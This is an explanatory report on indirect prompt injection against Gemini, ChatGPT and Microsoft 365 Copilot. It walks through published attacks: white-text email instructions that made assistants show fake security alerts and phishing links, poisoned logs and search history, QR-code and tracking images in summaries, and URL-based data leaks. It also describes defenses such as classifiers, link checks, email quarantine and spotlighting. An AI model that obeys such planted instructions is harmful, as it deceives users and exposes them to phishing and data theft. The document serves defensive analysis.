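An example from Google's later account shows what these additions leave uncovered. A user asks why last month's electric bill was $389, and Gemini works out that the heat pump has been starting at about 4 p.m., when electricity is expensive. Google imagines a spoofed email in the inbox with instructions for Gemini to send private details to an outside address, which the link rules are meant to prevent. But if the email instead contained instructions to blame a faulty meter, Gemini could comply without opening a suspicious link, running a command or changing anything,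 so only the classifiers and the model's own checks could catch the attack.

The remaining defense from 2025 is a notification, with a link to a help article, that Gemini shows users when it has blocked or filtered something. The notification appears only if another defense has detected a problem, so users get no warning about a deceptive answer that the other defenses missed.

### Which false answers Google treats as a flaw

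Google did not always regard a false alert in Gemini as something to fix. Martin and Yeung (2024) described one in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, almost nine months before Google's post. Martin and Yeung, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, emailed themselves a message containing an instruction in white text. When they asked Gemini about a trip, it warned that the user's password was compromised and gave a reset address resembling Google's. They had disguised the dots in the address so that it would not become a clickable link. It is unclear whether today's link redaction would recognise such an address.

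The results were similar in other Workspace products. Text in a presentation's speaker notes changed the summary that Gemini produced automatically when someone opened the file. In Drive, an instruction in one document altered the summary of another, and the first document could come from a different person's account. The Drive result makes filtering harder because the user may not know that the file corrupting the answer exists.

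Google closed the report on the Gmail case as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and replied similarly about the presentation. By June 2025 its position had changed, at least in public, since it was using a malicious email in Gmail as an example of what its classifiers should catch. Even so, the 0DIN demonstration a month later was very similar to the 2024 one, but used a phone number instead of a web address.

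It may still be unsettled which manipulated answers Google treats as security bugs. Android Authority describes another demonstration, in which invisible text led Gemini to recommend a malicious site selling discounted phones. Google reportedly dismissed the issue as not being a security bug.

Google did take action after Tenable got Gemini Cloud Assist to show a false message. The tool explains technical logs to people who run services on Google Cloud. Anyone who visits a public service can leave text in its log, because the visitor's browser sends a description of itself and the service records it. Tenable, acting as the attacker, used this to put an instruction in a log. When the person running the service asked Gemini to explain the log entry, its answer included the attacker's message and a phishing link. The interface hid most of the underlying text unless the user expanded it.

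In response, Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable. The fix is simple and reliable, and it works even when Safe Browsing has no record of the site. It is also limited, because the user can still read the false message and copy the address.

In Tenable's remaining finding, a malicious website could add entries to a visitor's Google search history, which Gemini then used to personalise its answers. The planted entries made Gemini include a link that would send the user's saved information to the attacker if the user clicked it. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity. Google withdrew the affected model and continued to strengthen the feature.

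In 2025, Google gave emails and files as examples of what its classifiers examine. Its later list adds web pages, search results and, more generally, tool output. Even a very good classifier may never examine a source that the application fails to recognise as untrusted. Logs and search history are easy to overlook because people don't usually think of them as messages from strangers.

### Faster fixes and missing results

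In his April 2026 post, Gavish describes how Google updates these defenses. A central policy engine holds the settings for the deterministic ones, including user confirmation, how Gemini handles web addresses, and tool chaining (which tools Gemini may use one after another). Lidzborski gave an example of a restriction on tool chaining: after an assistant opens private Workspace data, the application can stop it from fetching outside pages.

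Google can change these settings without retraining a model. In an emergency, it can add what Gavish calls a "point fix", such as a regular expression (a pattern that matches particular text). In principle, a pattern could quickly remove a known scam phone number from every answer, although Gavish does not mention this use. Attackers can usually evade a pattern by rewording or encoding the text, so a point fix is most useful as a stopgap while Google works on a broader defense.

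Google's work on these defenses starts with a catalog of attacks, collected from its own testers, automated attack programs, researchers who report flaws for a reward, and published accounts. Its staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, and record the technique and the type of harm. A system called Simula then generates variants of the attacks. Google uses some of them to retrain its classifiers and sets others aside to test the retrained versions. It also rewrites the instructions for the defenses that use a language model, and trains Gemini itself to ignore planted commands.

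Finally, Google runs simulated attacks against Gmail, Docs and other Workspace programs with a defense switched on and then off. This is a sound way to find out what one layer adds when the others are also running. The test is less informative about new kinds of attack, because the simulated attacks are variants of ones Google already knows, and a classifier that catches unseen variants can still miss a new kind of attack.

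Repeating each test also matters, because an attack can fail several times and then succeed. Lidzborski mentioned attacks that work once in ten attempts. Such an attack has a 90% chance of failing on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, a tester needs 29 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. According to the summary of his talk, Google's testers run each attack many times, but Gavish gives no number.

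He gives no results from the comparison either. Neither his post nor the 2025 post gives the classifiers' detection or false positive rates, or the attack success rate for Gemini with its defenses on. Google also doesn't report how many malicious links it redacts or how often it removes a good one. Gavish writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but he gives no figures for either.

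The posts contain two percentages, but neither measures these defenses. The 2025 post says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware, which describes the mail filter that runs before Gemini is involved. Gavish reports that the new process increased synthetic data generation by 75%. That may well give Google more test cases, but it doesn't show how many attacks still get through. Google's later account describes tests of the whole system before launch but also gives no rates.

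Google may have good reasons to withhold some details, since a precise list of what each classifier misses would help attackers. An overall false positive rate would reveal much less, and users would learn from it how often Gemini leaves out a harmless email.

For deceptive answers, the missing definition of a successful attack matters just as much. A program can easily check whether private data reached an outside server or an event disappeared from a calendar. Deciding whether a summary misleads its reader is harder, and Google doesn't say whether its tests attempt it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, examines Gemini under adaptive attack, but its scenarios are about data exfiltration.

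## ChatGPT's link check and the ChatGPhish report

Google uses Safe Browsing to judge whether a link leads to a dangerous page, while OpenAI's link check for ChatGPT, called Safe Url, tests whether a web address was already public, independently of anyone's conversation. A public address is unlikely to contain anything the user has told the assistant. OpenAI explained the rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026).

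Johann Rehberger, who reported the image leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft, had told OpenAI about the same leak in ChatGPT almost three years earlier, in early 2023. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an article on his blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI added a first version of the check in December 2023 but didn't explain what made an address count as safe. Rehberger found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps lacked it altogether. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and later described it in the January post and in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

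### How the check works

A web address can carry data to a website as well as identify a page. Websites commonly log every address that visitors request, including anything added at the end. If an attacker gets ChatGPT to load an address on the attacker's site that contains the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the site's log. The assistant's reply may not mention the request, and the application may make it in the background when it loads an image or previews a link.

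OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that scans public web pages and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or image, the application checks whether its exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, ChatGPT can load it. If not, the application either has the assistant try another website or warns the user that the link isn't verified and may share information from the conversation. The warning displays the address with options to copy or open it.

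As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it into a message.

The check is meant to catch attacks that get past the model's training. In a 2025 example given by OpenAI, an email written as a friendly follow-up to a meeting about restructuring contained instructions for an assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI applies the same check to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles long reports from many sources.

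### A private address and a public phishing page

Suppose Marta asks ChatGPT to plan a weekend in Bergen and has mentioned her email address earlier in the chat. One of the travel pages ChatGPT reads contains a planted instruction to load a map from maps.example/bergen.png?user=marta@mail.example. The crawler may have recorded maps.example/bergen.png, but it has almost certainly never seen the full URL, because someone would have had to publish it with Marta's email address included. The lookup finds no match, so ChatGPT doesn't load the map automatically.

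The application can do this without detecting the planted instruction or identifying who runs maps.example, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a persuasive story in the travel page instead of a crude command.

Some harmless addresses also fail the check. If Marta asks ChatGPT to look for a hotel room on particular dates, the address of the results page may contain those dates, and the crawler may never have come across that address. OpenAI doesn't say how often the check stops a legitimate page.

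Suppose a scammer puts a copy of a bank's login page at bank-help.example/login and posts the link on a public forum, where the crawler finds it and records the address. Later, a planted instruction makes ChatGPT tell a user to log in there. The address is in the index, so ChatGPT can load the page automatically. The check has served its purpose, because the address contains nothing from the conversation. The user loses the password only by typing it into the fake page.

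A phishing page's age affects this check and Safe Browsing in opposite ways. When the page is a few minutes old, it is probably missing from both OpenAI's index and Google's list of dangerous sites. OpenAI's check would then stop it, while a check against Google's list would let it through. A week later, Google may have listed the page as dangerous, but OpenAI's crawler may have recorded it as public. Using both checks would cover more of the page's lifetime than using either alone.

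Even when OpenAI's check stops a new phishing page, it warns the user that the link may share conversation data, not that the page may be phishing. The user may then see nothing personal in bank-help.example/login and conclude that it is safe to open.

### Why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a simpler rule that would let ChatGPT open links only to well-known websites. Many legitimate sites have addresses that forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and OpenAI expects people would learn to click through the warnings.

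Attackers can also exploit a trusted site by creating their own chatbot on it. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a malware campaign that used a custom chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT website. The chatbot sent users to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a Windows command that could install malware. The attackers also used Google Sites, Google's service for building web pages. They had set up the chatbot themselves, so they didn't need to inject instructions into anyone else's conversation, but any list of trusted sites would probably include the ChatGPT website.

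The table compares the two rules on four invented cases.

| Address | List of trusted sites | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| An old article on a small town's newspaper site | Warns, because the site is not on the list | Loads, if the crawler has recorded it |
| A famous site's search page with the user's email address added | Loads | Avoids it or warns |
| A famous site's address that forwards to an attacker's page | Loads, if the application checks only the first site | Loads, if the crawler has recorded it |
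| A week-old phishing page on an unknown site | Warns | Loads, if the crawler has recorded it |

The trusted list protects the user better in the last case. OpenAI chose its rule to prevent data theft, and the rule does that better than the list. The list would often be the better choice against phishing, despite the false alarms.

OpenAI didn't say in its January post whether the application also checks the final destination of a forwarding address. This matters because the owner can sometimes change that destination after a crawler has recorded the address.

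### What the rule does not guarantee

OpenAI intends the rule only to prevent the assistant from quietly leaking user-specific data "through the URL itself". It says the rule does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site won't try to manipulate its visitors, that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in every other respect. Rehberger also notes that the paper does not claim to stop indirect prompt injection.

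Attackers can also leak small amounts of information using only addresses that are already public, as Rehberger and OpenAI's paper both acknowledge.

*The Framing Gap* (2026), an outside study, tested whether planted instructions could make ChatGPT leak confidential data. ChatGPT leaked nothing in all 48 valid trials, while a model reached through a programming interface, without the ChatGPT application, leaked data in up to 100% of trials. The link check may have contributed to the difference, but the researchers couldn't see inside the product and don't attribute the result to any particular safeguard. If the 48 trials were independent, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

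Outgoing requests are still worth checking, because a filter that examines only the reply can miss data theft completely. In *Silent Egress* (2026), researchers built a test agent that automatically previewed web addresses. Planted instructions made it send data out about 89% of the time, while the user saw a harmless reply. Checks on the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. In phishing, by contrast, the outgoing requests may be harmless while the reply is false.

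### What Permiso tested

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, demonstrates this second kind of attack. Permiso's researchers opened a page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to ask ChatGPT for a summary. Firefox passed the page's content to ChatGPT, which displayed the summary on its own website.

The first page was a README, the introductory text of a software project, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Near its end, the researchers had added an instruction to format the answer as an ordinary summary followed by an account notice. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then reported that someone had added a new device to the user's account and included a link. The notice looked as though it came from ChatGPT, but the link led to a site the researchers had chosen.

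The researchers repeated the test on their own web page about Kosovo to rule out a problem specific to GitHub. ChatGPT again gave a normal summary followed by planted material, this time including a link under the heading "Additional Resources".

Permiso describes three kinds of planted item in the answers:

- Links were clickable, and no origin label showed that they came from the summarised page.
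- Images loaded automatically from outside servers. In one test, the image was a QR code, a square barcode that a phone can read as a web address.
- An image could also act as a tracker. Each time the answer appeared, the image request gave the server the user's IP address (which identifies an internet connection), the type of browser and the exact time.

Two separate failures produced these results. The model followed an instruction in the page, and the renderer then turned the model's output into working links and images. A model that resisted the instruction would have prevented the whole deception, while a stricter renderer would have prevented only the link and the QR code.

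Permiso says the problem isn't a flaw in Firefox, and that any browser-based summariser is at risk if it displays untrusted links or images without clearly separating them from its own text. However, Permiso tested only ChatGPT through Firefox for this report. It doesn't give the number of attempts or name the model, so the screenshots and server logs show that the attack can work but not how reliably.

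eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes the planted instructions as hidden. Permiso says only that it added them to the pages and doesn't describe a method of hiding them. If they were in plain view, deleting invisible text would not have helped.

### Why a QR code escapes checks on the desktop

Several protections can help when someone clicks an ordinary link on a computer. The user can first hover over the link to see where it leads, and the browser can check the address against a list of dangerous sites. An employer's security software may also block it. If the user reaches a fake login page, a password manager can detect that the domain is wrong and leave the password blank.

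A QR code encodes its destination in the pattern of an image. Hovering over the image may show where the file is stored, but not where the code leads. The user scans the code with a phone, so the page opens on the phone and not in the computer's browser. The phone may be on a mobile network, where the employer's filter doesn't apply.

Many phone camera apps show part of a QR code's address before opening it, and a phone's browser can also warn about dangerous sites. Permiso's narrower claim, that a QR code gets past the defenses on the desktop, is still convincing.

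OpenAI's link check has the same gap if it examines only the image's address. Suppose a QR code stored at pictures.example/code.png leads to the fake bank page. If the crawler has recorded the picture's address, the rule allows ChatGPT to display the code, wherever it leads. A filter that extracts links from the answer's text would also miss the bank page. To catch it, the application would have to decode the QR code and check the address inside. Blocking outside images entirely, as Google does in Gemini, is more dependable.

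### How the images fit with the January rule

OpenAI said in January that ChatGPT could load an image automatically if its exact address was already in the crawler's index. Four months later, Permiso reported that ChatGPT loaded a QR code from the researchers' own online storage and another image through a URL shortener, a service that creates a short address that forwards to a longer one. Neither address seems likely to have been in the index.

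No source explains the difference. Permiso doesn't mention the January rule, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Permiso's findings. At least three explanations fit the published facts.

The crawler may already have recorded the images' addresses from the GitHub page where the researchers had put them, if that page was public for long enough before the test. In that case, the link check would have worked as designed.

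ChatGPT may instead have treated the addresses as if the user had supplied them. Firefox passes the page's content to ChatGPT when the user asks for a summary. If that content arrives as part of the user's message, the exception Rehberger describes for addresses the user typed might also cover every address in the page. This would be a serious weakness, because the attacker wrote the page.

The third possibility is that this part of ChatGPT didn't apply the check. Rehberger had warned that some OpenAI developers might not know to use the safeguard, and the early gaps in the macOS and iOS apps show that this kind of omission had happened before.

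Researchers could test these explanations by placing an image with a new, random address on a page that no crawler has visited. They could then check whether the image loads when Firefox passes the page to ChatGPT and when ChatGPT opens the page itself. If the image loaded only in the first case, the cause would probably be how ChatGPT handles text from the browser.

The automatic loading doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's narrow guarantee, because the images had fixed addresses that contained nothing from the conversation. The server received the user's IP address and browser type with the request, as it would from any visitor. An attacker can still use that information to confirm that a particular target has read a particular page through ChatGPT.

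### OpenAI's response to the report

Permiso reported the problem on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles reports of security flaws for companies. The next day, OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it didn't have enough detail to repeat the test. Permiso sent a longer version on 1 May, with screenshots and clearer steps. This report was classified as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso asked to discuss the impact further on 7 May and published its findings on 29 May.

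The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already had a report it considered equivalent, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI planned a fix. Origo's *Riasztást adtak ki, súlyosan sebezhető a ChatGPT* (2026), a Hungarian account of reporting by the technology news site The Register, says that the researchers disputed the label and got no answer. OpenAI didn't reply to The Register's questions either.

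CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) claims that The Register independently reproduced the attack on the day Permiso published it, but Origo's account of The Register's report doesn't mention any such test. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed, which leaves Permiso's own demonstration as the main evidence.

It is also unknown whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Two days after publication, eWeek inferred from Permiso's timeline, not from a new test, that it apparently hadn't. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a fix since then, although it could have changed the renderer or the model without saying so.

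eWeek advised people to avoid asking ChatGPT to summarise web pages, or to do so only with trusted sites. The second part of that advice is weak protection, because Permiso's first test used GitHub, a well-known site where anyone can publish a page.

### An optional mode that limits images

A week after Permiso published its report, OpenAI began offering a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode to personal accounts, as Willison (2026) noted on 5 June. OpenAI had first announced the setting in February, so it wasn't a response to ChatGPhish. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes it as an option for people and organisations with sensitive data.

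In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, and Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user, are off. ChatGPT also may not display images in ordinary answers, which could block Permiso's QR code and tracking image.

OpenAI does not list clickable links among the features that Lockdown Mode restricts. It states on the help page that a planted instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. A user who turned on Lockdown Mode could therefore read a false claim that someone had added a new device to their account, and might still have a link to click.

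## Microsoft Copilot: one email, three interfaces, different results

On 12 March 2026, eleven weeks before its report on ChatGPT, Permiso published a similar finding about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes emails that made Copilot add a false security alert to its summaries. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26133 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

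Permiso's researchers tested the same kind of email in three places where people ask Copilot for a summary: the Summarize button at the top of a message in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program.

### What each interface did

The first email was short, with an obvious instruction to put a harmless film catchphrase in the answer. The researchers then added ordinary business text to make the email longer and more natural.

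| Interface | Short email, obvious instruction | Longer, natural email |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook's Summarize button | Refused to summarise | Sometimes gave a normal summary, sometimes included fragments of the planted text |
| Outlook's Copilot pane | No separate result | Often ignored the instruction or refused to answer |
| Copilot in Teams | No separate result | Gave a normal summary with the planted text at the end |

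In some email programs, the pane also followed the hidden instructions, but Permiso doesn't say which programs, or whether this happened with the short email or the long one.

The report doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts, so "sometimes" could mean one time in three or one in fifty. Some of the differences could be due to chance. If two interfaces each followed an instruction half the time, a single attempt on each would give different results half the time.

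Permiso doesn't explain why the longer email worked better. A detector that evaluates the whole message may be less likely to flag one suspicious line among many innocent ones, but this is a guess.

In a more realistic test, the planted text produced an "Action Required" section that warned of a sign-in from an unrecognised device and offered a link. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher credited with the discovery, told Underhill that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became inside Copilot's interface (*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). This is Ahmeti's judgment, since Permiso doesn't report showing the summaries to ordinary users.

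### Why the official record is about stolen data

Permiso also got Copilot to search the user's recent Teams messages with a colleague and put some of what it found into the link. Clicking the link to "secure" the account could have sent those details to the attacker.

The official record mainly concerns this leak. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, gives Microsoft's title as "Information Disclosure" and lists no known exploitation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) rates the severity 7.1 out of 10, based on a high impact on confidentiality (what the attacker can learn) and a low impact on integrity (what the attacker can alter). With no impact on confidentiality and everything else unchanged, the standard formula would give 4.3, so the same false alert without the leak would drop from "high" to "medium".

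This is consistent with Microsoft's 2025 position that an injection is a vulnerability only if it has a security impact. But Microsoft also gives high scores to some flaws that don't leak data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42893 — Microsoft Outlook for iOS Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) lists a later Copilot flaw that disclosed nothing but scored 7.5 because its impact on integrity was high. The entry doesn't specify what an attacker could alter, so it is unclear whether a false summary would count as a high integrity impact.

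### From report to patch

Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft acknowledged the report on 26 January, discussed it with the researchers the next day and reproduced the behaviour on 28 January. It had begun releasing fixes by 17 February and finished on 11 March, 47 days after the report.

According to Permiso, Microsoft identified contributing factors on 29 and 30 January in how certain programs rendered answers and handled links. This suggests that at least part of the fix changed how answers are displayed. Permiso doesn't describe the changes or say that it repeated its tests afterwards. If Microsoft changed only the rendering and link handling, a planted instruction might still make Copilot add a false warning in plain text.

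The problem extended well beyond the three interfaces that Permiso tested. Positive Technologies lists 29 affected products, including versions of Excel, Power BI and the Edge browser for different devices. GCVE lists Copilot's Android app as vulnerable below a certain version, so some users were protected only after they updated the app.

### The layers Microsoft describes

Microsoft had described its defenses in July 2025, six months before Permiso's report. The first are spotlighting and system prompts written to resist injection.

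*Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) introduced the next defense, an injection classifier offered as a service for developers. Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. It only detects attacks, and each application decides whether to block the text or respond in some other way. Two applications could therefore get the same result for an email and treat it differently. This could explain the differences Permiso saw, though nobody has shown that it did.

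Microsoft says in its Copilot documentation that injection classifiers run at multiple layers. In a post about its Defender security software, Microsoft explains that when the classifiers detect planted instructions in material Copilot has retrieved, Copilot ignores those instructions. Microsoft also says in the documentation that it hired an outside company, Casaba Security, to test nine Copilot implementations across its office programs, and that it fixed the problems Casaba found. Testing the implementations separately makes sense if they can fail in different ways.

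The remaining layers limit what an attack can achieve. Copilot can read only what its user is allowed to read, actions require the user's consent, and Microsoft blocks leaks through outside images. None of this prevents Copilot from showing a false sentence. The documentation advises users to apply their own judgment because answers may be inaccurate.

On the day Permiso published its findings, Microsoft released a guide for security teams that recommends tools with input cleaning, content filters and guardrails. The guide describes the result as "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries". That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2025 account, in which the company expected some injections to get through.

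### How Copilot treats links

Safe Links, part of the paid security service Defender for Office 365, checks a link's destination when the user clicks it. Gandhi (2025) announced in *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* that Safe Links now covered links in Copilot Chat on computers and in several mobile apps, including Outlook and Teams. Word, Excel and PowerPoint were to follow. The announcement doesn't mention Outlook's Summarize button.

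Users without Defender get a simpler check of the site's reputation when they click a link. Paying customers also get an analysis of how the site behaves, which can detect malicious sites not yet known, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Both checks can catch a page that turns malicious after Copilot writes the summary.

Gandhi also announced a change that weakens a different safeguard. Copilot Chat had been redacting links from its answers, but it would now keep links whose addresses appeared in the grounding data, the material Copilot had retrieved to write the answer. This makes summaries more useful, since someone who asks about a conference invitation probably wants the registration link. But the rule also keeps a phishing link that the sender planted in the email, as does the link grounding that Lidzborski recommended at Google.

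Copilot would redact the link with Teams details added if it compared the full address, but not if it compared only the website's name. Gandhi doesn't say which comparison Microsoft uses.

### The email filter in Defender

In July 2026, Microsoft began a public preview of a filter that acts before Copilot is involved. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, says Defender for Office 365 will detect emails containing injected instructions, classify them as "High Confidence Phish" and quarantine them automatically. The filter is on by default, but only for organisations with Defender's Plan 2 or the Microsoft 365 E5 subscription. Microsoft postponed the general release from early September to early October 2026.

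According to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), the filter scans the subject, the body with its HTML and styling, hidden or off-screen text, quoted and forwarded messages, and encoded passages, which Defender first converts to a standard form. Defender then classifies the message with the help of a language model and its usual signs of a suspicious email. The article doesn't list attachments among the scanned content, although it names them as a place to hide instructions.

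How well the filter handles deceptive answers is less certain. Microsoft's notice mentions attacks meant to steal information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt, but not attacks meant to mislead the user. The filter may catch these attacks too, because a hidden instruction to an assistant looks suspicious whatever its purpose. O365Reports gives the example of a hidden line that makes Copilot report an unpaid invoice as paid, but doesn't describe testing it. Microsoft's notice gives no detection or false positive rates.

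A false alarm in Defender harms the user more than one in an output filter, because Defender withholds the whole email, while a filter might remove one good phone number from a summary. An administrator can release the email, but by default the system deletes quarantined messages after 15 days, according to O365Reports. A customer's real invoice could be lost if nobody checks the quarantine in time.

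### What hidden characters in email turned out to be

Microsoft's work on the filter also produced some evidence of how often one method of hiding text appears in real email. Microsoft (2026) describes a search for messages containing Unicode tag characters, which are largely obsolete and which most programs don't display. They include an invisible copy of every ordinary letter, so an attacker can use them to write text that a model may read but a person can't see.

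The first version of the search matched harmless emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded them, most of the remaining hits came from security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing or forwarding such messages.

A campaign of fake business loans raised the daily count from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. In the messages Microsoft examined, the senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" to keep spam filters from recognising them, but had not hidden any instructions for an assistant. Other checks that didn't depend on these characters caught over 99% of the messages.

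The search shows that hidden characters alone are poor evidence of an attack on an assistant. It covered only one way of hiding text, so it doesn't measure how common injected instructions are in email overall. Microsoft recommends removing hidden characters before an email reaches an AI system, which works against both the loan scammers' trick and hidden instructions.

### Files, chats and older emails

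Defender's filter protects all three interfaces Permiso tested, because a quarantined email never reaches them. But it covers only email. Collab365 Spaces' *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* points out that the filter does not make files, Teams messages or web pages safe. If someone put the planted paragraph in a shared document instead of an email, the filter would not examine it.

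Defender has a separate feature for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. When Microsoft detects a planted instruction during a Copilot conversation, the feature can alert a security team and identify the file, which the team can then remove. The person reading the answer does not receive this alert.

Shared mailboxes, such as a company's support address, are another possible gap, since Copilot can read their messages for anyone with access. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that any shared mailbox receiving outside email should therefore have a Plan 2 licence too.

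The filter works during delivery, so organisations can't rely on it for messages that arrived before they had it. For those, Office 365 IT Pros points to a separate rule that stops Copilot from using any external email, including email already in the mailbox. The rule also works without Plan 2. *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (Ferreira, 2025) describes a control of this type that Microsoft had planned in 2025. XPIA is Microsoft's abbreviation for indirect prompt injection. The plan included labels for external emails and a way for users to see which messages Copilot had left out.

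Blocking external email is deterministic and doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. But a salesperson can then no longer get summaries of customers' messages, which may be the main reason for having Copilot. The block suits a department that handles secrets better than one that answers enquiries.

### Putting the check where every answer passes

Permiso observes that people think of Copilot as one product and will use whichever interface gives them an answer. If Copilot refuses in Outlook, the user may therefore try Teams.

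In an invented example, 100 people receive the same malicious email and first use Outlook's Summarize button. Ninety get a refusal, five get a clean summary and five see the false alert. If half of the 90 then try Teams, and it shows the alert to 60% of them, another 27 people see it. Outlook's failure rate is only 5%, but 32 of the 100 people have seen the alert. An interface's own failure rate can therefore understate how many people see the alert. Ignoring the planted instruction and summarising the rest of the email has an advantage over refusing, because a user who has a good summary has no reason to look for another.

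The remedy is to check all answers in one place. In a product like Copilot, a service could examine the model's finished answer before sending it to Outlook, Teams or a phone. The filter described earlier for phone numbers, links and alarms could run there. Any new interface would then have the same protection from its first day, and developers would have to correct a mistake only once.

A central check isn't enough, because each program has its own renderer. One may display a web address as plain text while another turns it into a link. The service would have to send a list of approved links with the answer, and each program would have to make only those clickable. An old version of an app that didn't apply the list could still display a dangerous link, so the renderers need testing too.

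A filter that needs the finished answer also makes users wait for text that assistants often show as the model writes it. Microsoft's guide for developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists delays and false positives among the drawbacks of adding layers of protection. The guide recommends building a final layer into an assistant's "skills", its individual capabilities. That can work, but only if developers remember to do it for every new skill.

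Flaws in individual parts of Copilot continued to appear after March. Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, a data theft flaw in Copilot's Enterprise Search that Microsoft has since fixed, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55145 — Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) lists another in Outlook. A shared check might not have stopped either one. An attacker who finds a way past a shared check can also use the same trick in every interface, so it is safer to keep the local checks too, even if they repeat some of the work.

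## Marking untrusted text for the model

Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to mark outside text for the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) introduced it and tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Microsoft has since added it to Prompt Shields, its service for developers.

### One sentence, marked three ways

In every version, the application transforms the outside text and adds a passage to the system prompt explaining the transformation and instructing the model not to obey anything in that text. Here is a harmless sentence from the building manager's email in each version.

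| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `The lift is closed on Tuesday.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The lift is closed on Tuesday.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^lift^is^closed^on^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIGxpZnQgaXMgY2xvc2VkIG9uIFR1ZXNkYXku` |

Delimiting puts a symbol at each end of the untrusted text. In a long email, a planted instruction may be hundreds of words from the nearest symbol. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so the marking runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the text in base64, which represents any data with 64 characters. Anyone can decode base64, and a capable model can do so while it works, but the encoded text looks nothing like a user's request.

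None of these methods depends on detecting the attack, so the manager's hidden line about free cake gets the same marks as the sentence about the lift.

Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. They compare it to the way early telephone networks separated control signals from callers' voices on the same line. Engineers gave the signals a different pitch, which prevented accidental confusion, but some people learned to imitate the tones and made free calls. Phone companies solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel. Like the different pitch, spotlighting separates instructions from data more clearly, but both still travel in one stream of tokens.

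### Results on older models

For their tests, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They asked three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to summarise the documents or answer questions about them.

Without a defense, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the planted instruction in roughly 50 to 60% of the summaries. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference when the document was unmarked. Adding delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half.

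Datamarking did much better, reducing the rate in the summaries to 3.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 40% to zero for text-davinci-003. When the models answered questions, the rates were 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1% for GPT-4 and zero for text-davinci-003. Encoding reduced the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero in the summaries and 1.8% in the questions. The paper's headline figure of less than 2% therefore fits the encoding results better than the datamarking results.

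The researchers tested whether marking the text hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests. These covered reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, word meanings and the tone of film reviews. Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made mistakes decoding the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well in most tests.

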